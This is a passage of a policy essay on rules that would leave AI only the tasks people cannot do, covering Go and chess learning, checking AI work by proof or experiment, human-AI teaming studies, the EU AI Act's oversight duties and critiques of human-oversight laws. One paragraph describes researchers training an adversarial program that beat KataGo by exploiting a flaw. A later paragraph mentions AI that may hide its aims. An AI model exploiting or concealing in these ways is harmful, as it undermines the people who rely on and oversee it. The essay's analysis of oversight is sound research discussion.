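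Because a program judged the play, players could have raised their scores by memorising the openings that programs prefer. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that the largest gains came early in the game, where memory helps most. But players also made fewer and less serious errors, and younger players gained more. A small chess study by Schut and colleagues (2025) also suggests that players can learn more than openings from a program. Four top grandmasters got better at certain kinds of position after studying how DeepMind's AlphaZero played them.

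This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine that is better than they are. Go players have an advantage over mathematicians, however, because tournaments forbid AI during play, which in effect reserves the contest for people, and players can use the machine to prepare. They can also keep playing new games, whereas a conjecture can be proved for the first time only once. A student can still attempt a solved problem without looking at the answer, but will not earn a doctorate by solving it. Go players have lost some of their incentive too. Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even the best human player could no longer be the best at Go.

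Better players are not necessarily better at finding a machine's faults. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman program that many players use for practice. It won more than 97% of their games by exploiting KataGo's frequent failure to protect a large ring of stones. One of the researchers, the amateur Kellin Pelrine, learned the technique and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. People could easily exploit the flaw once they knew about it, but years of studying KataGo's moves had not revealed it.

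### Where the strict rule would send AI

If the aim is oversight, how people can check a piece of work matters more than whether they could have done it.

| How people check the work | Example | What people still have to judge | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Whether the statement is the right one | Works only for exact statements |
| Experiment | New drug | What to measure, and for how long | Slow, and can miss rare harms |
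| Repeating the work | Physics calculation | Which answer is right when two differ | Experts make mistakes too |
| Expert judgement alone | Fifty-year pension plan | Nearly everything | Their judgement may not be good enough |

A formal proof or a good experiment lets people oversee work they could not have done themselves. A machine's proof checked in Lean may even receive better oversight than most human proofs do, as the mistaken proof of 2019 suggests. The strict rule would interfere with this because trained people can translate many finished proofs into Lean, though slowly. AI could therefore look for a new proof but could not help translate it into a form that is easy to check.

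Oversight is weakest when experts have only their own judgement to go on. Suppose an AI designs a pension system to last 50 years, taking account of more than any economist could. Economists can check its arithmetic and question its assumptions. But if a recommendation looks wrong to them, they can't easily tell whether the AI has made a mistake or noticed something they missed, a task that Bainbridge called impossible. The country also can't try both options over the same 50 years and compare the results.

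A government could reduce the problem by trying the system in one region first, or by asking the AI for short-term forecasts and comparing them with what happens. Either step would test part of the question, though a good record over three years is limited evidence about the next 47. The strict rule requires neither precaution. It would let the AI design the whole pension system because no economist could, but forbid it to calculate next year's payments, which any competent actuary could check.

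## Applying the rule to a general-purpose AI model

The same AI model could design the pension system and calculate next year's payments. Older machines were easier to restrict because each did one kind of work. A government that wanted people to weave saris could ban the use of power looms to make them. A general-purpose model does many unrelated tasks on request, so under a strict rule somebody has to decide whether a person could have done each one.

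### Five requests at a hospital

Suppose a hospital gives its staff a single AI assistant, and they ask it to do five tasks. The strict rule can forbid or allow each one, depending on what "no human can do it" means.

| Request | Forbidden if the test is whether | Allowed if the test is whether |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft a letter to a patient | A person could write it | A person could write it in five seconds |
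| Read one scan | Any radiologist could read it | Anyone on duty tonight could read it |
| Read 10,000 scans by morning | The country has enough radiologists | This hospital has enough radiologists |
| Translate for a patient when no interpreter is present | Any interpreter could do it | Anyone in the room could do it |
| Design a new protein | A team could do it with a laboratory, ordinary software and several years | One person could do it with pencil and paper |

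Read most literally, the rule allows the model to do a task only if no person anywhere could do it, given enough time. This forbids the first four requests and perhaps the fifth. The patient who needs an interpreter would have to wait for a human one, even in an emergency.

Looser readings of the rule allow almost everything. If speed counts as part of the task, nearly all of an AI's work is beyond human ability, including the letter. If human ability is judged by who is on duty, the hospital can make its AI comply with the rule by taking radiologists off the night shift.

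Whether reading the 10,000 scans is beyond human ability also depends on whether the rule considers cost. At five minutes each, the scans would take 833 hours to read, so finishing them in a 12-hour night would require 70 radiologists. A hospital with enough money might be able to hire that many, so a rule that ignores cost would forbid the AI. A rule that considers cost would need to specify how much is too much.

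Whether a task is beyond human ability also depends on which tools the human may use. Most people would say that a chemist can design a protein even if she needs a computer to do it. But if her computer may run AI, she can do everything the AI can, so no task is beyond human ability and the rule permits no automation. The rule therefore has to specify which software counts as AI and which is an ordinary tool.

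Researchers run into the same difficulty when they measure human performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives several examples from 2023–2025. The AI scores are out of date, but the human results still show the problem. In a test of AI research tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

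In another test, 21 physicians averaged 20% on 304 difficult diagnostic cases. They were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from searching online or consulting colleagues. A regulator could conclude that people cannot diagnose such cases, even though specialists working normally might diagnose many of them. On a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, yet almost every puzzle was solved by at least one person. Whether those puzzles are within human ability depends on whether the regulator judges ability by a typical person or by the best one.

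### The rule as a set

Suppose a regulator settles all these questions. Call the tasks that AI can do *A* and the tasks that humans can do *H*. The strict rule then divides the AI's abilities in two:

permitted = *A* − *H* (tasks AI can do and humans cannot)

forbidden = *A* ∩ *H* (tasks both can do)

Even with a clear definition of *H*, this leads to three problems.

The rule is hard to apply when people can do a task once but not in bulk. Suppose the regulator measures human ability by what a hospital's own staff can do, and they can read 400 scans a night. The hospital could not use AI to read 400 scans, but it could use AI to read 401. It could qualify by letting scans pile up or by pooling them with another hospital's. Using AI for these scans would also take away the routine work from which radiologists get most of their practice.

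The regulator could close this loophole by judging each scan separately, but the work could then be divided further. A computer's calculations consist of simple steps, and a person could do any one of them with pencil and paper, so even the protein design is within human ability if it is judged by its smallest parts. The regulator has to choose a unit of work, and the principle of leaving AI only what people cannot do doesn't specify one.

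The rule also becomes looser when it fails to preserve a skill, because the task then drops out of *H* and AI may do it. For example, a regulator might count finding adenomas as a human ability only while doctors find them in at least 25% of patients. At the four Polish colonoscopy centres, the unaided rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That regulator would have banned the AI at first and allowed it a few months later, because the doctors were doing worse. The doctors would then get even less practice, so the task would be unlikely to return to *H*. A practice floor instead requires staff who fall below the standard to practise more.

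As a supporter could point out, people would keep their skills under a strict rule because they would still do all the work, as long as everyone obeyed and employers kept training newcomers. But a skill can disappear because a hospital stops taking trainees, or because staff use AI secretly, as some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies did. If a hospital's staff broke the rule for long enough to forget how to read scans, the hospital would then be complying with it. And if the regulator judged human ability by each hospital's own staff, a hospital could dismiss its radiologists and lawfully replace them with AI the next day.

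The third problem is cost. As AI improves, *A* covers more of *H*, so the rule forbids automating more tasks, and automating each one would have saved more money. Suppose a hospital has 100 kinds of task and does one of each. If AI can do ten of them for $4 less each than a person, the rule costs the hospital $40. If AI can do 90 of them for $38 less each, the rule costs it $3,420. When AI can do everything people can do, the rule forbids automating any task in *H*.

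### Three possible repairs

A regulator could fix *H* at a particular date, for example by forbidding AI to do whatever qualified professionals could do in 2026 without AI and in normal working time. If people later lost a skill, that would no longer make it legal for AI to do the task. But if the last person able to read a certain kind of scan retired, the law would still forbid AI to read it, and no human could. This risk would give hospitals a strong reason to train replacements, but patients would suffer if hospitals failed to do so.

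A fixed baseline would also go out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that by 2018 most American workers had specialties that did not exist in 1940, so a baseline set in 1940 would not have covered their work. The rule would also grow more burdensome over time, since no task could ever leave the forbidden set.

A list of reserved tasks is simpler because nobody has to measure human ability. If "reading a diagnostic scan" is on the list, the hospital may not use AI for any scan, however many there are. But the list is hard to police with a general-purpose model, as Illinois found with chatbots. A doctor can ask the assistant to describe a picture without calling it a scan. The people who write the list also need a reason to include one task and leave out another. Being within human ability doesn't distinguish them, because it applies to letters as much as to scans. If the reason is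 that radiologists must be able to take over during an outage, the list's writers could ask how much practice that requires, which may be much less than reading every scan.

Limiting where or when a model can be used avoids the need to classify tasks. The hospital could switch off the assistant in the scan-reading room every Friday, and a medical school could keep it out of examinations. Go tournaments already forbid AI during play but let players prepare with it. Such limits suit a general-purpose model well because switching it off stops every use at once, so nobody has to inspect the requests. Staff could still use their own phones, and the hospital would need an exception for emergencies. But a hospital that uses AI on the other six days has replaced the strict rule with a practice floor, a minimum amount of work that staff do without AI.

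### Are people and AI better together?

A complement rule requires a person to take part, whether or not humans could do the task alone, so a doctor could edit the assistant's letter and a radiologist could read a scan with its help. The translation is harder to fit under this rule. If nobody in the room speaks the patient's language, nobody can tell whether the assistant has translated correctly, and a doctor who approves its words is not really taking part.

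Where a person can take part, supporters of the rule usually expect the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone. The evidence for this is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved on the person's result by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person lowered the AI's result by 0.54 when the AI was better.

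Most of those experiments used simple systems that predate today's models, and their results varied widely. But a later study of diagnosis had a similar result. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. People may also try less hard when the machine is good. Recruiters with a more accurate AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately made less accurate.

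In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a more recent, small model from OpenAI, on questions covering specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and spotting deception. More than 420 members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers took the majority answer to each. They then combined the two sets of answers automatically, using the human answer when the AI's answer seemed uncertain or the people seemed more confident.

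| Who answered the 952 test questions | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| One person | 43.5% |
| The majority of several people | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| Best combination | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, and the study was far too small to show that it was real. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have raised the score to about 78%, but the computer had no such method. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance.

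Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of this gain came from people adopting the AI's answer when it was right, and on those questions they improved by 17.4 points. A supervisor is needed mainly when the AI is wrong, and on those questions people improved by only 5.3 points, which could easily be chance.

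The participants were not specialists, so the results for experts could be quite different. In conversations where an AI might be hiding its aims, people were better at noticing social manipulation, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. That is a good reason to keep looking for ways to combine them. But the best combination left at least 93% of questions to the AI alone. A complement rule would forbid this if it required a person to take part in every answer.

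### Why the benefit may be temporary

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that helps to explain when a team does better. In the model, a person and an AI each see some of the clues to an unknown quantity, such as the size of a tumour, and some clues are available to both. The person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, and so counts the shared clues twice. For example, a radiologist does this if the AI's agreement makes her more confident when both have looked at the same shadow on the same scan.

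Let the person's clues and the general background knowledge each be worth 1 unit of evidence, and let the AI's clues be worth *a*. If a share *λ* of the AI's clues are ones the person already has, the average squared errors are

person alone: 1/2

AI alone: 1/(1 + *a*)

together: 1/(2 + *a*) + 2*λa*/(2 + *a*)²

The last term is the penalty for overlap, and it includes both the double counting and the new information that the AI fails to add. The table shows the errors when 60% of the AI's clues are shared. The last column is for a person who knows exactly which clues are shared and adjusts for them.

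| Value of the AI's clues | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Together, with ideal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

In this example, working with the weak AI makes the person slightly worse. A person and an equally good AI do better together than either does alone, but a stronger AI does better without the person. The team is best only when the AI's clues are worth between 0.4 and about 1.21 units. If less than half the clues are shared, even a weak AI helps, though a strong enough one still does better alone. If more than three-quarters are shared, the team is never best.

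This suggests that a complement rule could improve results when a legislature passes it and worsen them a few years later, even if the rule stays the same. But the decline depends on people continuing to misuse the AI's advice. With ideal use, the person always adds something, although only 0.003 in the last row. Amin and colleagues suggest training people to allow for shared evidence and building AI to predict what people miss.

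Pairing can be very valuable when the clues are independent. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. The chance of disease is only 6.5% if one of them flags a patient, but 83.1% if both do. A hospital could get this benefit by having the doctor and the AI each read the same patient's results before seeing the other's answer, provided they tend to make different mistakes.

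Neither study accounts for the practice that people get from staying involved. A hospital might accept slightly worse readings now so that its radiologists could cope with an outage later. It could then compare that loss of accuracy with the drawbacks of providing the practice through AI-free sessions.

### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act regulates uses of AI according to how much harm they could do. It bans a few uses, which since 2 December 2026 have included making realistic sexual images of people without their consent. It requires human oversight for uses classified as high-risk. These rules do not depend on whether a person could have done the task, so the Act does not need to define human ability.

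Gan and Gan explain that two articles of the Act set out most of the oversight duties. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore requires more than a formal sign-off, but it does not reserve any tasks for people or set a minimum amount of practice.

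These duties do not apply yet. The original date for most of them was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them on 8 July 2026:

| Type of high-risk AI | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by certain safety laws, including those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

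The later deadline would apply to the assistant's scan reading if it counted as a medical device that needed outside assessment. Drafting a letter would probably not be high-risk. A system on the market before its deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements, and its maker can keep selling the same model, as long as the design does not change significantly.

One reason for the delay was a shortage of the technical standards that developers can follow to show they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

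The 2026 changes also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Employers and developers once had to ensure that the people using AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union made this change to reduce the burden on small firms. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains.

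*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the European Union has only given itself more time. Someone worried about oversight could make the opposite complaint, that hospitals don't have to show until 2028 that anyone competent is supervising this kind of AI.

### Can people do what oversight laws ask?

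Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that competent overseers would be enough. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government use of algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 relied on officials' freedom to disagree with the machine, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

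In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms", Ben Green found little evidence that people could do what any of the policies he reviewed required. An organisation can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone to approve them. Officials who are free to overrule an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London trusted a face-recognition system too much, and thought its matches were right about three times as often as they were. Explaining how an algorithm works did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

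Green also objects that these rules make bad algorithms easier to adopt. A government can answer criticism of the software by pointing to the person who supervises it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

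A Wisconsin case shows how hard it is to write a complement rule for such decisions. The state's supreme court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, but only if the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a decision, because it can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

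Much of this evidence concerns predictions about people, which are unusually hard to check. A judge, for example, cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green goes too far in suggesting that judging a prediction is generally harder than making one, at least if he means to include other kinds of AI output. A doctor can check the facts in an AI-written letter faster than she could write the letter herself. Green also cites a child-welfare service in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People can sometimes oversee AI usefully, but a law should not assume that they will.

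Before a government agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Unlike a complement rule, Green's proposal would let an algorithm do most or all of the work if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

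### Setting standards for performance

Regulators could make compliance with the Act easier to test without reserving any tasks for people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* proposes that they set measurable standards for people and AI working together, such as the share of errors they catch and how often people intervene, and require people to maintain their competence, as pilots must. The legal scholar Melanie Fink has since applied Green's criticism to Article 14. These standards would partly answer it, because a hospital would have to show that its overseers notice mistakes.

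The hospital would need separate standards for results with and without the assistant. Good results with the assistant could hide a loss of skill among radiologists, and radiologists who were still skilled could approve whatever the assistant produced in routine work.

The number of test cases matters too. If radiologists must catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors to pass, one who catches 90% of errors in the long run would fail about a third of the time. With 100 planted errors and a pass mark of 80, she would almost always pass, while one who catches only 70% would pass about 2% of the time. A hospital could spread the 100 errors over several months of normal work so that staff did not know which cases were tests, but someone would have to correct each one before it affected a patient.

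The five requests would need different checks. For scans, the hospital should test the radiologists with and without the assistant. For translations, an interpreter could review a sample of recordings, since there is no point in testing doctors who do not speak the language. A laboratory can test whether the protein works. For the letter, a doctor only needs to check the facts, and nobody has to show that she could still write it quickly by hand. The hospital would also have to repeat the tests of radiologists working with the assistant whenever the supplier replaced the model, because a new version may make mistakes that the staff have not learned to look for.
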